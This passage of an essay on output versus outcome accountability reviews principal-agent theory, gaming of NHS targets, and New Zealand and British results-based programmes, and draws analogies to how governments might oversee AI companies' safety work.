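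The result depends heavily on how much of the valuable work the output measure misses. If standard testing were the task worth twice as much, so that f = (2, 1), and the outcome measure changed to match, counting test results would yield a surplus of 2. The outcome measure would be better only when rσ² was below 1.25. So people who disagree about output accountability may disagree about what share of good safety work appears on a list of deliverables, and no general principle about control can settle that question.

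The manager's reward can also depend on both measures. If each is rewarded at its best rate, the surplus is 0.5 + 8/(4 + rσ²). This is always more than with the output measure alone, and more than with the outcome measure alone whenever there is any noise. The best weight on the outcome shrinks as the noise grows but never reaches zero, which is consistent with the informativeness principle.

The model assumes that a little more effort always changes the outcome a little, which poorly describes catastrophes so rare that most years have none. It also assumes that the tasks are equally hard and do not affect each other. Budde gives an example in which doing one task makes the other easier, and a badly matched measure can then be better than a perfectly matched one if the agent dislikes risk enough. If writing up standard attacks gave the testers ideas for new ones, the count of test results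 would look better as a measure than it does in the table.

In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) found that empirical studies had also not supported well the theory's prediction that employers will use weaker incentives where results are more uncertain. Prendergast's explanation is that employers in uncertain settings don't know what workers should be doing, so they let the workers decide and pay them for results. Governments overseeing AI companies are similarly unsure what the companies should be doing, which is a reason not to rely only on a list of tasks that officials have written in advance.

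### When tasks compete for the same effort

In Baker's model, the manager neglects new attacks because searching for them earns nothing. Standard testing doesn't make the search harder in the model, but in practice the two tasks compete for the same working hours. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed this case by assuming that how burdensome work is depends on the total time spent. They also assumed that people don't mind working up to a certain number of hours, so an employee on a fixed wage will work those hours and divide them as the employer asks.

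Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail, and without some care the job is worthless. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, only hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the builder moves every hour to speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. In Baker's model a clean measure of part of the job was still worth 0.5, but here using such a measure is worse than using none.

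This challenges the controllability argument more directly than the informativeness principle does. The builder controls the finishing date better than anything else about the job, but rewarding it would be a mistake. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström said that employees tend to like measures they can control, such as costs, but that these often cover only part of what matters. The employer can encourage the unmeasured work either by rewarding it, even imperfectly, or by rewarding the measured work less.

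Holmström thought something like this probably contributed to the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration is easy to measure. How strictly people follow safety rules is harder to monitor, and a short delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry very little risk.

Other support for the theory comes from how firms pay people. Holmström and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, some of which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent agents in others. Difficulty in measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a company would use its own employees. Similarly, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of near-identical chain-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees also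 own the long-term value of the business, so a strong incentive to sell today is less likely to make them neglect it. New Zealand's ministers owned the departments and paid them by output, a combination that is risky according to the theory.

The theory also suggests separating the jobs. If some people do only the work that is easy to measure and others do only the rest, the employer can give the first group strong incentives without drawing anyone away from the unmeasured work. An AI company could have one team run the standard tests to a strict schedule and pay another a fixed salary, with no quota, to look for new attacks. This works for researchers who want to do the work anyway. It is less clear that it works for a company as a whole, because the case for a fixed wage depends on the agent doing some of the unmeasured work unprompted, and a company racing its competitors may not.

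### Wilson's four kinds of agency

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe the outputs and whether they can observe the outcomes. He used "outputs" to mean what employees do from day to day, which is closer to an activity than to a finished report.

| | Managers can observe the outcome | Managers cannot observe the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **They can observe the work** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
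| **They cannot observe the work** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a school |

The case for output accountability is strongest in procedural agencies, where managers can check the work but not its results. Outcome accountability fits craft agencies better. A military commander, for example, can see who holds the hill but not what each platoon did to take it. In coping agencies neither kind of accountability works well, and managers who need a number are likely to use whatever they can count.

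AI safety work falls into more than one of these groups. One job is securing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. An auditor can check who has access to the weights, whether the company encrypts them and how often it tests its defences. The outcome, that nobody steals them, is hard to observe because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. This makes the job procedural and a good candidate for output accountability. The fit is not perfect, since a company can observe a small version of the outcome by hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. Known thefts should also count against the company. By Holmström's reasoning, a discovered theft is informative about its precautions even if the thief was unusually skilled, though a year without a discovery is much less informative.

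Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, looks like coping work. Anyone can count the papers, but outsiders, and even managers, can't easily tell whether a researcher spent the past six months on the most important problem or the most publishable one. The outcome is how future models behave, which may not be clear for years and depends on many other people's work. But some of this research can become craft work. If one team secretly plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it, the result is visible within weeks, even if nobody can follow how the second team decided where to look. Such a test is informative only to the extent that planted flaws resemble those that arise on their own.

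Much alignment research is hard to test this way. A company could still promise to publish twenty papers a year, and an auditor could easily check that it had. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, though, the company might get better research by giving the same people a fixed budget and not counting their papers.

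## How output targets changed behaviour in public services

In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a builder who earns a bonus for speed stops taking care. From 2001 to 2005, the British government gave health service managers in England a strong incentive to do the same. It published yearly ratings, from zero to three stars, for trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). Each rating used about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" counted most, and many of these concerned speed, such as how long patients waited for an operation. A trust that failed its key targets got no stars, and its chief executive could lose the job.

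These were output targets, because speed is a quality of the service a trust delivers. The ratings took little account of the outcome, which is whether patients recover. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but published no star ratings, so researchers could compare what happened with and without the ratings.

### When a part stands for the whole

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the English system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet economic planning, which also produced impressive figures at first. They first noted that targets leave things out, because a government prioritises some of an organisation's work over the rest. Even within the priority work, managers can measure some things well, some badly and some not at all. A hospital can measure waiting times fairly well. It can count deaths, but a high count may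 only mean that it takes sicker patients. It has no usable figures for much of the care it gives.

Setting a target for the part of a service that managers can measure well means using that part to represent the whole. Bevan and Hood call this synecdoche, after the figure of speech. It does no harm as long as the measured and unmeasured parts improve together. They often do before anyone sets a target, but the target can break that connection. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this when the British government tried to control inflation in the 1980s through targets for the money supply. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control people, because the people change what they do.

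Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming, all well known from the Soviet Union:

- **Ratchet effects** arise when officials base next year's target on this year's performance. A Soviet factory director who beat the plan by 25 percent would face a much harder plan the next year, so a sensible director beat it by 5 percent. Researchers also found ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.
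- **Threshold effects** arise when everyone faces the same target. Those just below it try harder, those above it can relax, and those far below may give up. Medical Xpress (2023) reports a study that found such an effect around the NHS target of treating patients within 18 weeks. The researchers suggest that hospitals close to the target acted to clear it while those far from it did not bother, though they had not designed the study to establish motives. The effect disappeared only in 2020–22, when the pandemic put the target out of reach for most hospitals.
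- **Output distortion** means meeting a target at the expense of work that has no target. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Threshold effects and the ratchet effect are hard to fix together. Officials can avoid threshold effects by basing each organisation's target on its own record, but that strengthens the ratchet effect. A single national target weakens the ratchet effect, but organisations then crowd around the threshold again.

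The amount of gaming also depends on who is working towards the target. Bevan and Hood distinguish four types of people. "Saints" volunteer their own failures, as a London trust did when it twice reported bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work on its own initiative. "Honest triers" neither advertise nor disguise their failures. Their example is the Bristol hospital that did not try to hide the evidence when many children died after heart surgery. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but will game the target if they have reason to. When family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, many practices reportedly stopped booking appointments further ahead than that.

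"Rational maniacs" do not share the goals at all and falsify records to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical check on death rates, applied to old data, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so if he had known about the check, he would probably have stayed below its threshold and made it useless for detecting him, as Goodhart's law predicts.

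A system of targets works as intended if most people are saints or honest triers and remain so. Bevan and Hood feared that honest managers would start gaming the targets if they got one star while others who gamed got three. They could not say how many managers belonged to each type. The studies they drew on found gaming in 7 to 33 percent of the organisations examined, but nobody had looked for it systematically.

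### Reaching patients within eight minutes

All four countries of the UK adopted the same target for ambulances to reach 75 percent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes, but only England made it a key target in a published rating. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) compared the results in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. The English trusts also recorded how often they reached less serious calls within eight minutes. They had no target for these calls, so the records allow a second comparison within England.

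| Calls reached within eight minutes | 2000–01, before the ratings | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls (key target) | 3 of 32 trusts reached 75%; range 42–87% | 26 of 31 trusts reached 75%; range 68–88% |
| Less serious calls (no target) | 1 of 32 trusts reached 75%; range 35–82% | 1 of 31 trusts reached 75%; range 27–85% |

Performance improved greatly where the target applied and hardly at all elsewhere. Trusts may also have neglected less serious calls. They were supposed to reach 95 percent of these within 14 minutes in towns or 19 minutes in rural areas, but this target counted for less in the ratings. The number of trusts that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04.

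Ambulance services outside England fell well short of the target. Wales and Scotland were reaching fewer than 60 percent of life-threatening calls in time in the middle of the decade, and Northern Ireland reached 51 percent in 2005–06. The comparison is less fair to Scotland and Northern Ireland, which had later deadlines, but Wales had the same deadline as England. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65 percent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. Lack of money does not seem to be the reason, since auditors found that Wales spent more per head on ambulances than rural services in England did.

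Some English trusts misreported their response times. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, a health regulator, plotted how many calls each trust had recorded at each response time. In an accurate record, the number falls unevenly as the times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes. Some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few calls just after it. The inspectors extended the trend between seven and eight minutes to predict how many calls should have taken between eight and nine, and compared the prediction with the record. They concluded that staff in around a third of trusts had "corrected" late arrivals to make them look punctual.

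The most blatant corrections to response times would have raised an ambulance trust's figure by at most 6 percent, while performance had improved by up to 20 percent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin reasonably conclude that much of the improvement was real. But the 6 percent limit applies to only one kind of cheating. Each trust decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Trusts also started the clock at different points. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

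The eight-minute target for ambulances was meant to save lives. Earlier research in Scotland had found that about 6 percent of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital survived to go home, and had estimated that this would rise to 8 percent if ambulances reached them within eight minutes and 10 percent if they did so within five. That research was done before anyone was under pressure to meet the target. Once they were, some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes, so rural patients waited longer. Staff often complained that arriving a second late and saving the patient counted as a failure. The ratings did not include how often crews restarted a patient's heart, which would have been a much better measure of whether the target was saving lives.

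### Waiting for an operation

The government set English hospitals a maximum waiting time for planned operations and shortened it in stages, from 18 months in 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. By March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list in England had officially waited more than a year, compared with 10 percent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

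In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues tested whether the targets had shortened waits. They measured how waits changed in England after 2000 and subtracted the change in Scotland, assuming that both countries would have followed the same trend without the targets. By this estimate, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th percentile, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. English hospitals also admitted 11 percent more patients for planned treatment than the Scottish trend implied, so they had not shortened waits by treating fewer people.

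Propper and colleagues then looked for the damage that critics had predicted. They found no reduction in emergency admissions, and hospitals under more pressure from the targets were no slower to admit urgent cases. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland. This is large compared with the average of 1.7 percent, and it is at least evidence against a general decline in care.

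They did find that hospitals manipulated their lists. A hospital could suspend a patient who was unfit or unavailable for treatment, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or remove the patient from the list. For every extra percentage point of patients at risk of passing the limit, suspensions rose by about 2 percent and removals by about 2.5 percent. Some of these suspensions and removals may have been legitimate. But the death rates cover only patients whom a hospital treated, so they would not include deaths among people who left the list without being treated.

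Deaths are also a crude measure of quality. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary from a British health economics organisation, describes a study of 161 English trusts in which shorter average waits were associated with higher readmission rates, possibly because hospitals sent some patients home too early. The correlation does not establish that early discharge caused the readmissions, but Propper and colleagues' figures on deaths could miss this sort of harm.

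According to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, the other UK governments were eventually persuaded and reduced their own waits, and Scotland caught up with England after it strengthened accountability against targets. LSE is describing the influence of its own professor, Bevan, who had led the Commission's work on star ratings before he studied them. Still, Scotland's catching up in this way suggests that England's lead was not mostly an accounting trick.

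### Why publishing the ratings mattered

Wales and Scotland also had targets, so a target alone was apparently not enough. Bevan and Hamblin considered three ways in which measuring performance might improve it. Professionals might improve once they learn they are doing badly, patients might move to better hospitals, or managers might act because published bad results hurt their reputation. Bevan and Hamblin found little evidence for the first two and a good deal for the third.

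Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in Wisconsin by the health researcher Judith Hibbard and colleagues. They ranked 24 hospitals on deaths and complications and publicised the results through newspapers, libraries and community groups. They gave a second group a private report and a third group none. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Competition cannot explain the difference, because these hospitals neither lost nor gained patients and their managers had not expected them to. Managers of hospitals with poor scores said they were worried about their hospitals' reputations.

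Hibbard concluded that a system has this effect if it ranks organisations, reaches a wide audience, is easy for the public to understand and is repeated later so that people can see which organisations have improved. England's star ratings met all four conditions. Scotland had published hospital death rates since the 1980s but took care not to present them as a league table, and hospital staff rarely used them.

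The English evidence cannot separate the effect of shame from the effect of fear of dismissal. After the first ratings in 2001, the health secretary called the twelve hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin acknowledge that separating these effects would require further research. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to influence AI companies by ranking them on safety, because a ranking's publisher can embarrass a chief executive but usually cannot dismiss one.

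Public shaming can also do harm. Nurses at one hospital rated zero stars asked for changing rooms because strangers who saw their uniforms were accosting them in the street. In New York, where the state published death rates after heart surgery, economists found that the reports gave hospitals and surgeons a reason to turn away the patients who were hardest to treat. Bevan and Hamblin argue that any system strong enough to improve performance will also tempt people to cheat, so its designers should plan for cheating from the start.

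### The four-hour rule and its effect on deaths

The rule that emergency departments must admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours drew especially strong criticism. Official figures showed that the share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood collected reports that some hospitals met the target by cancelling operations and bringing in extra staff for the weeks in which the government measured performance. Others reportedly left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time, which kept the ambulances from answering other calls.

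*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) examined data from all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. It looked for neglect of other work and for gaming that made the figures look better than the service was. It found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the harmful side effects that critics had suggested. This contradicts Bevan and Hood's account less than it seems to. Their examples establish that some hospitals behaved badly, while Kelman and Friedman's data suggest that such behaviour was not common or serious enough to show up in the national figures.

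Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied whether the rule affected how many patients died. They used records of 24.7 million emergency department visits between 2011 and 2013, when hospitals had to deal with 95 percent of patients within the time limit. They had no reliable data from before the rule and no comparable hospitals exempt from it, so they used the same records to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

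A graph of how long patients stayed has a large spike just before four hours. Gruber and colleagues assumed that the rule affected only stays of roughly three to six and a half hours. They fitted a smooth curve to all the other stays and extended it across that range to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the rule. They did the same for deaths and other results. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them into the period before four hours would raise the death rate for that period even if the rule harmed nobody. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to those who still stayed longer than four hours.

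The rule shortened the stays of the patients it affected by 21 minutes on average and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent. After a year the reduction was about 3 percent. Shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, seem to have been the cause. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits had shortened most. The fall did not depend on how full the wards were, although full wards made doctors much less likely to meet the rule by admitting people.

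Doctors distorted their decisions to meet the rule. They admitted about 12 percent more of the affected patients than they otherwise would have, and these extra patients received hardly any additional treatment on the wards. Gruber and colleagues think that many of the admissions were made just to end the recorded wait. The extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent. Gruber and colleagues still put the cost of the rule at about $43,000 for each year of life saved, which is low by American standards and near the upper limit of what Britain usually accepts.

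The weakest point in the method is the assumption that doctors did not choose whom to hurry. Gruber and colleagues tested it by comparing patients on facts that doctors could not alter, such as age. The hurried patients were the same age as the others but had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true reduction in deaths larger than the estimate. The result also applies only to the pressure of the four-hour limit itself, with staff numbers and computer systems held constant, and not to the other changes hospitals made after the government introduced the rule.

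Gruber and colleagues provide the most important evidence in favour of output targets in health care, and their findings complicate the idea of gaming. They found a cluster of waiting times at the limit and a rush of pointless admissions, as a critic would expect. Patients were still more likely to survive, because waiting was bad for them and the target measured waiting time directly.

### When to count a trainee

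A job training programme in the United States used a measure much less closely tied to its purpose. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, local agencies earned money according to how many of their trainees had jobs when they left the programme, and how much those jobs paid. Having a job is an early outcome, not an output, but the agencies had a good deal of control over the figure because they could decide when a trainee officially left.

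Suppose an agency earns an award if 60 percent of the trainees who leave its programme in a year have jobs. A hundred people have finished their training, and 58 of them have found work. If the agency keeps ten of the others enrolled until next year, its rate becomes 58 out of 90, or 64 percent, and it earns the award. An agency that is far above the standard, or has no hope of reaching it, has an incentive to count all its jobless trainees now, when they won't affect its award, and start the next year without them.

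Courty and Marschke's *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* examined whether this practice only affected bookkeeping or also took staff time and other resources away from training, and found that it harmed the programme's real goal.

The short-term measures would have been a poor guide even if they had been reported honestly. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) compared them with the programme's long-term effect on the people it trained. The two were only weakly related, and sometimes a better score went with a smaller benefit. One reason this can happen is that a trainee who would have found a job anyway counts as a success, while someone whose prospects improve slowly may count as a failure.

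Critics had worried most about cream skimming (choosing the applicants who are easiest to place in work), but Heckman and colleagues found that it made little difference to the programme's efficiency. They also found that agencies responded to the standards. The agencies were therefore working towards a number that was a poor measure of whether training had helped anyone.

### Four situations that produce the same figure

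When an organisation reports that it has met a target, Bevan and Hood point out that any of four things may have happened:

1. All is well, including in the work that nobody measures.
2. The organisation has done the measured work well but neglected the rest, like the hospital that cancelled follow-up eye appointments.
3. It has met the target in a way that defeats the purpose, like the doctors who met the 48-hour target by refusing to book ahead.
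4. It has missed the target and disguised the fact, like the ambulance trusts that altered their response times.

The reported figure is the same each time, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

False records often leave traces in the data, but a spike at the limit shows only that people cared about the limit, not that they falsified records. Gruber and colleagues tested whether hospitals had invented times in their emergency records by checking the last digits, which should be evenly spread from 0 to 9 if the times are genuine. They estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 percent of records.

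A second source that the organisation does not control is better still. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed recalled leaving within that time. Patients may misjudge the time, but a 19-point gap would justify an audit.

Neglect shows up only in figures for work that has no target, such as the less serious ambulance calls. But once managers know which of these figures an inspector will check, those become targets too. Bevan and Hood therefore recommend some randomness in inspections. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are, but they slow down because they do not know which ones are switched on. Inspectors could likewise publish their general standards but not what they will examine or when. Visiting in person also helps, because staff often tell inspectors things that never appear in the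 statistics.

Somebody has to measure a target's purpose to find out whether an organisation has met the target but defeated the purpose. Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose comparing how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after people are rewarded for it. If the correlation falls, people are probably gaming the measure, and their data from a public sector organisation fitted this prediction. An AI company's safety test could be checked in the same way if the company had kept scores from before it began publishing them and outsiders had a separate estimate of how often people misused each model. But a falling correlation would not show what had gone wrong, because neglect, empty compliance and false records could all cause it.

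There is no direct test for the situation in which all is well. It becomes more believable when people look hard for the other three situations and don't find them, but in England hardly anyone looked. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the data behind the star ratings and suspected that ministers preferred not to know. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders for altering response times. Bevan and Hamblin report that its control room staff were still altering them up to three years later, changing the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

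## What happened when people were held to outcomes

New Zealand returned to outcomes in stages. In 2001, twelve years after making departments answerable for outputs, the government asked them to explain what those outputs did for society and to form groups around shared outcomes. Interest had faded by about 2004. In *Interagency Performance Targets*, Scott and Boyd (2017) attribute this to outcomes changing too slowly for anyone to connect them with what a group had done. Departments then formed looser "sectors", such as justice and natural resources, and their overseers praised the sectors with the most active committees and the most joint statements.

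In 2012 the government tried again with a programme called Better Public Services. The cabinet chose ten long-standing problems, set a numerical five-year target for each, and promised to publish progress every six months. Several departments were responsible for each problem, and their chief executives had to solve it together without extra money.

### Ten targets shared between departments

Most of the targets were for intermediate outcomes. Scott and Boyd found that these worked best when a group could see the effect of a new idea within about six months, as with rheumatic fever, a disease that can damage children's hearts. The target was to cut new cases by two thirds. Health officials began with more screening, but six months later the rate had hardly moved, and publicity also did little. Officials had known for some time that overcrowded housing raises the risk, but health and housing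 records were in separate systems that were hard to join. Missing the target pushed officials to join the records.

In Auckland they used the combined records to find children at risk and move their families into government-supported housing. New cases then fell by 45 percent in six months. Fewer than 200 children went to hospital with the disease each year, so chance may explain part of the fall over such a short period. But under a contract for a set number of screenings, the first six months would have counted as a success.

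The table shows the original targets alongside official figures reproduced in *Latest Better Public Services results* (November 2016), a post on the right-leaning blog Kiwiblog.

| Measure | At the start | Late 2016 | Original target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants fully immunised | 84.0% | 92.8% | 95% |
| Rheumatic fever, hospital cases per 100,000 people | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| New school pupils who had attended early education | 94.7% | 96.6% | 98% |
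| Children with confirmed physical abuse | 3,294 | 3,002 | Just over 2,900 |
| 18-year-olds with the basic school qualification | 74.3% | 83.3% | 85% |
| Crimes per 10,000 people | 1,099 | 844 | 15% lower (about 934) |
| Violent crimes per 10,000 people | 117 | 105 | 20% lower (about 94) |

Every figure had improved, but only total crime had reached its target, and it had begun to rise again in the latest year. Scott and Boyd exaggerate a little when they write that the programme halved both rheumatic fever and the number of children missing early education. The falls were 43 and 36 percent on these figures.

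By March 2017 the government considered seven targets on track and four in need of more work, according to RNZ's *Govt likely to miss violent crime target* (2017). It missed the target for violent crime and in May replaced it with an easier one, as RNZ's *Govt softens target for reducing violent crime* (2017) reported. The new target left out family and sexual violence. VINE's *Government introduces new Better Public Services targets* (2017) quotes the official reason, that reported offences would probably rise as more victims came forward. This outcome is hard to measure, because a rise in reports can mean that the police are doing better. But the change left the government without a main target for some of the most serious violence.

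Success against crime made performance on the reoffending target look worse. The number of reoffenders kept falling, but the *rate* of reoffending rose because fewer people were committing a first or minor offence and the remaining offenders were more likely to offend again. Officials redesigned the measure. Another group was on course to cut what businesses spend dealing with government until Parliament passed a health and safety law that raised it.

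Scott and Boyd found no sign of systematic gaming. They accept that police could lower the crime rate by dealing with minor offences informally, but think it would be very hard to fake vaccinations or cases of rheumatic fever. Police did record at least some crimes falsely. The NZ Herald reported that police in Counties Manukau had wrongly reclassified burglaries as other offences or incidents that did not count in the statistics. The story came out a week before the government announced a 16 percent fall in crime, though it is not clear that the national target was the reason police reclassified the burglaries.

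The gains in school qualifications are also open to doubt, since qualifications are easier to inflate than vaccination counts. *Deconstructing the government's report card*, a post on the left-leaning blog The Standard, cites an international expert who attributed rising pass rates to grade inflation. It also notes that New Zealand's fifteen-year-olds did worse in international tests in 2012 than in 2009, but those tests mostly predate the target, so they are poor evidence of its effect.

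### Why shared responsibility may have worked

The State Services Commission, which employed the chief executives, arrived at shared responsibility by trial and error. It first named a lead chief executive for each group of problems, and the other chief executives felt less committed. By 2014 it was judging each chief executive's contribution, but it could see only whether they cooperated, and the chief executives complained that it was missing much of their work. By 2016 it gave all the chief executives responsible for a group of problems the same assessment, and their bonuses depended on the group's results.

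Scott and Boyd call this system "undoubtedly unfair", because it can reward someone who did nothing and punish someone who did a great deal. It breaks the rule that people should answer only for what they control. They still think it worked best, because chief executives concentrated on solving the problem instead of showing that any failure was somebody else's fault. Most of the successful groups also had only two or three departments at the centre, which helped because people tend to put in less effort as a group grows.

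The government's way of reporting progress probably helped too. It published graphs of each trend and treated a large improvement that fell just short of the target as good news, so meeting the exact target mattered less. Reporting this way reduces the threshold effects that Bevan and Hood described in English hospitals. But the government did make three targets harder in 2014 after rapid early progress, which can start a ratchet effect.

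The evidence that shared responsibility caused the improvements is weaker than the evidence that the figures improved. Scott and Boyd considered six other explanations, including existing trends, extra money and gaming, and concluded that none could explain all ten improvements. But different explanations could account for different improvements. Scott and Boyd had no comparison group of equally stubborn problems that the government had left alone, and the Commission adopted shared responsibility in its full form only in 2016, after most of the progress. They also evaluated the programme for the government that ran it, and Boyd worked for the Commission.

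*Lessons from New Zealand's Better Public Services Reforms* (Orange, 2016) puts more weight on motivation. Orange, who led work on the reforms at the Commission, writes that their designers had relied entirely on accountability, incentives and measurement. But the ten problems happened to be ones that many officials had joined the public service to solve. If that made the difference, the same system might do much less for a target that nobody cares about.

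In January 2018 a new government announced that the programme would not continue in that form, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Measuring Agency Results*.

### Emergency housing and the current targets

New Zealand has since adopted nine new targets, most of them for 2030. *Target Quarterly Report Summary and Fact Sheets* (2026), from the prime minister's department (DPMC), reports mixed results up to June 2026. The number of children and young people with serious and persistent offending behaviour has fallen from 1,100 to 814, already below the target of 900. The share of eighth-year pupils at the expected level in maths has risen only from 22 to 24 percent, against a target of 80. The number of people on the main unemployment benefit was supposed to fall from 190,000 to 140,000 but has risen to 218,500, even though 1,400 more people left the benefit for work in the latest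 quarter than a year earlier. According to RNZ's *How many of the government's 9 key targets has it achieved?*, the responsible agencies rate their own progress.

The most striking success is in emergency housing, mostly motel rooms that the government pays for when people have nowhere else to go. The target was to cut the number of households living there by 75 percent. The number fell from 3,141 in December 2023 to 591 a year later, which met the target five years early. However, RNZ (2025) reported that nobody knew where one in five of those leaving had gone. By June 2026 the number of households was down to 459.

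The government can reduce this figure by finding people homes or by turning them away, and it did both. It had moved 1,128 households with priority status into social housing by June 2026, and it had tightened the entry rules in August 2024. The Ministry of Housing and Urban Development's *Homelessness insights June 2025* (2025) shows that officials refused 4 percent of applications in March 2024 and 32 percent a year later. The ministry thought the number of people living without shelter had grown faster than the population since the 2023 census. The ministry's *Homelessness insights To 30 September 2025* (2025) shows that outreach workers in Auckland were in contact with 426 people sleeping in cars, streets and parks in September 2024 and 940 a year later.

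The Spinoff's *Why homelessness is worse under this government* argues that the tighter rules are possibly the best explanation. In the National Party's *Ministers release Homelessness Insights Report* (2025), ministers reply that the number of people without shelter also rose by 37 percent between 2018 and 2023, when the government was spending heavily on emergency housing. The later figures vary by place, with a slight fall in Wellington. The ministry says it can't separate the effects of policy from those of the economy. The timing makes it plausible that the rules contributed, but nobody has shown how much.

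Part of the problem with the target "fewer people in emergency housing" is that it measures an output, though it sounds like an outcome. It counts how much of a service the government provides, not whether people have somewhere to live, which is the outcome.

### Counting families "turned around"

In April 2012 the British government launched Troubled Families, a £448 million programme to "turn around" 120,000 families in England. All 152 of the larger local councils took part. CIPFA's *No benefit from Troubled Families programme* (2016) reports that a council could be paid up to £4,000 for each family. Part of the money depended on results. A council could claim for a family if, for example, the children were back at school and crime had fallen for a set period, or if an adult had moved into lasting work.

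According to *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), the figure of 120,000 families came from a survey of families with at least five of seven disadvantages, such as bad housing, low income or a mother with mental health problems. The programme then chose families by different criteria, including crime, truancy and unemployment. Nobody had estimated how many families in England met those criteria, but each council received a quota based on the 120,000.

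By 2015 the department in charge was claiming a success rate of almost 100 percent, according to Chris Mills Blog (2016). For the official evaluation, Day and colleagues matched families in the programme with similar families outside it, using government records such as those on benefits, crime and schooling. They also interviewed 495 families who had started about nine months earlier and 314 who were about to start or had just started. They found no consistent evidence of an effect on employment, school attendance or child welfare. Community Care's *Troubled Families scheme 'had no significant impact'* (2016) quotes their explanation that comparable families outside the programme had changed in similar ways.

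The count and the evaluation can both be right. Suppose a council takes on 100 families and 70 of them meet the payment criteria a year later. The council can truthfully report 70 families turned around, whatever effect the programme had. If 70 of 100 similar families who got no help also improved, the programme had no effect. If only 50 of them improved, it raised the number by 20. If 80 improved, it did harm.

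A high count of improved families is quite likely even if a programme does nothing, because councils choose families when things are going badly, and some bad periods end without help as teenagers grow out of trouble and adults find work. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme cases to be less extreme when measured again. Payment by results also gives councils a reason to look for families who are already improving. Similarly, if an AI company introduces a safeguard after a bad month of misuse and then reports a better month, the improvement alone doesn't show that the safeguard worked.

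The programme may have had an effect that the evaluation did not detect. Families may have needed longer to change, and matching may have missed differences between the two groups. Interviews with council staff suggested that the programme had got local services to work together more. The government designed a better evaluation for the next phase, and the *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020* found a positive effect on some outcomes against a matched comparison group.

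But the government announced in June 2013, more than three years before Day and colleagues' report came out, that it would extend the programme to another 400,000 families. It let the councils with the best results start early.

### Paying for jobs

The Work Programme, which began in 2011, was a purer case of payment by results. The British government paid companies and charities mainly for getting long-term unemployed people into jobs and keeping them there, and left the choice of methods almost entirely to these providers. Earlier schemes had led to cream skimming and to "parking", doing as little as possible for the people hardest to place. The government tried to prevent both by paying more for harder cases. A provider could earn up to about £3,800 for an unemployed young person and about £13,700 for some people who had been on sickness benefits for years.

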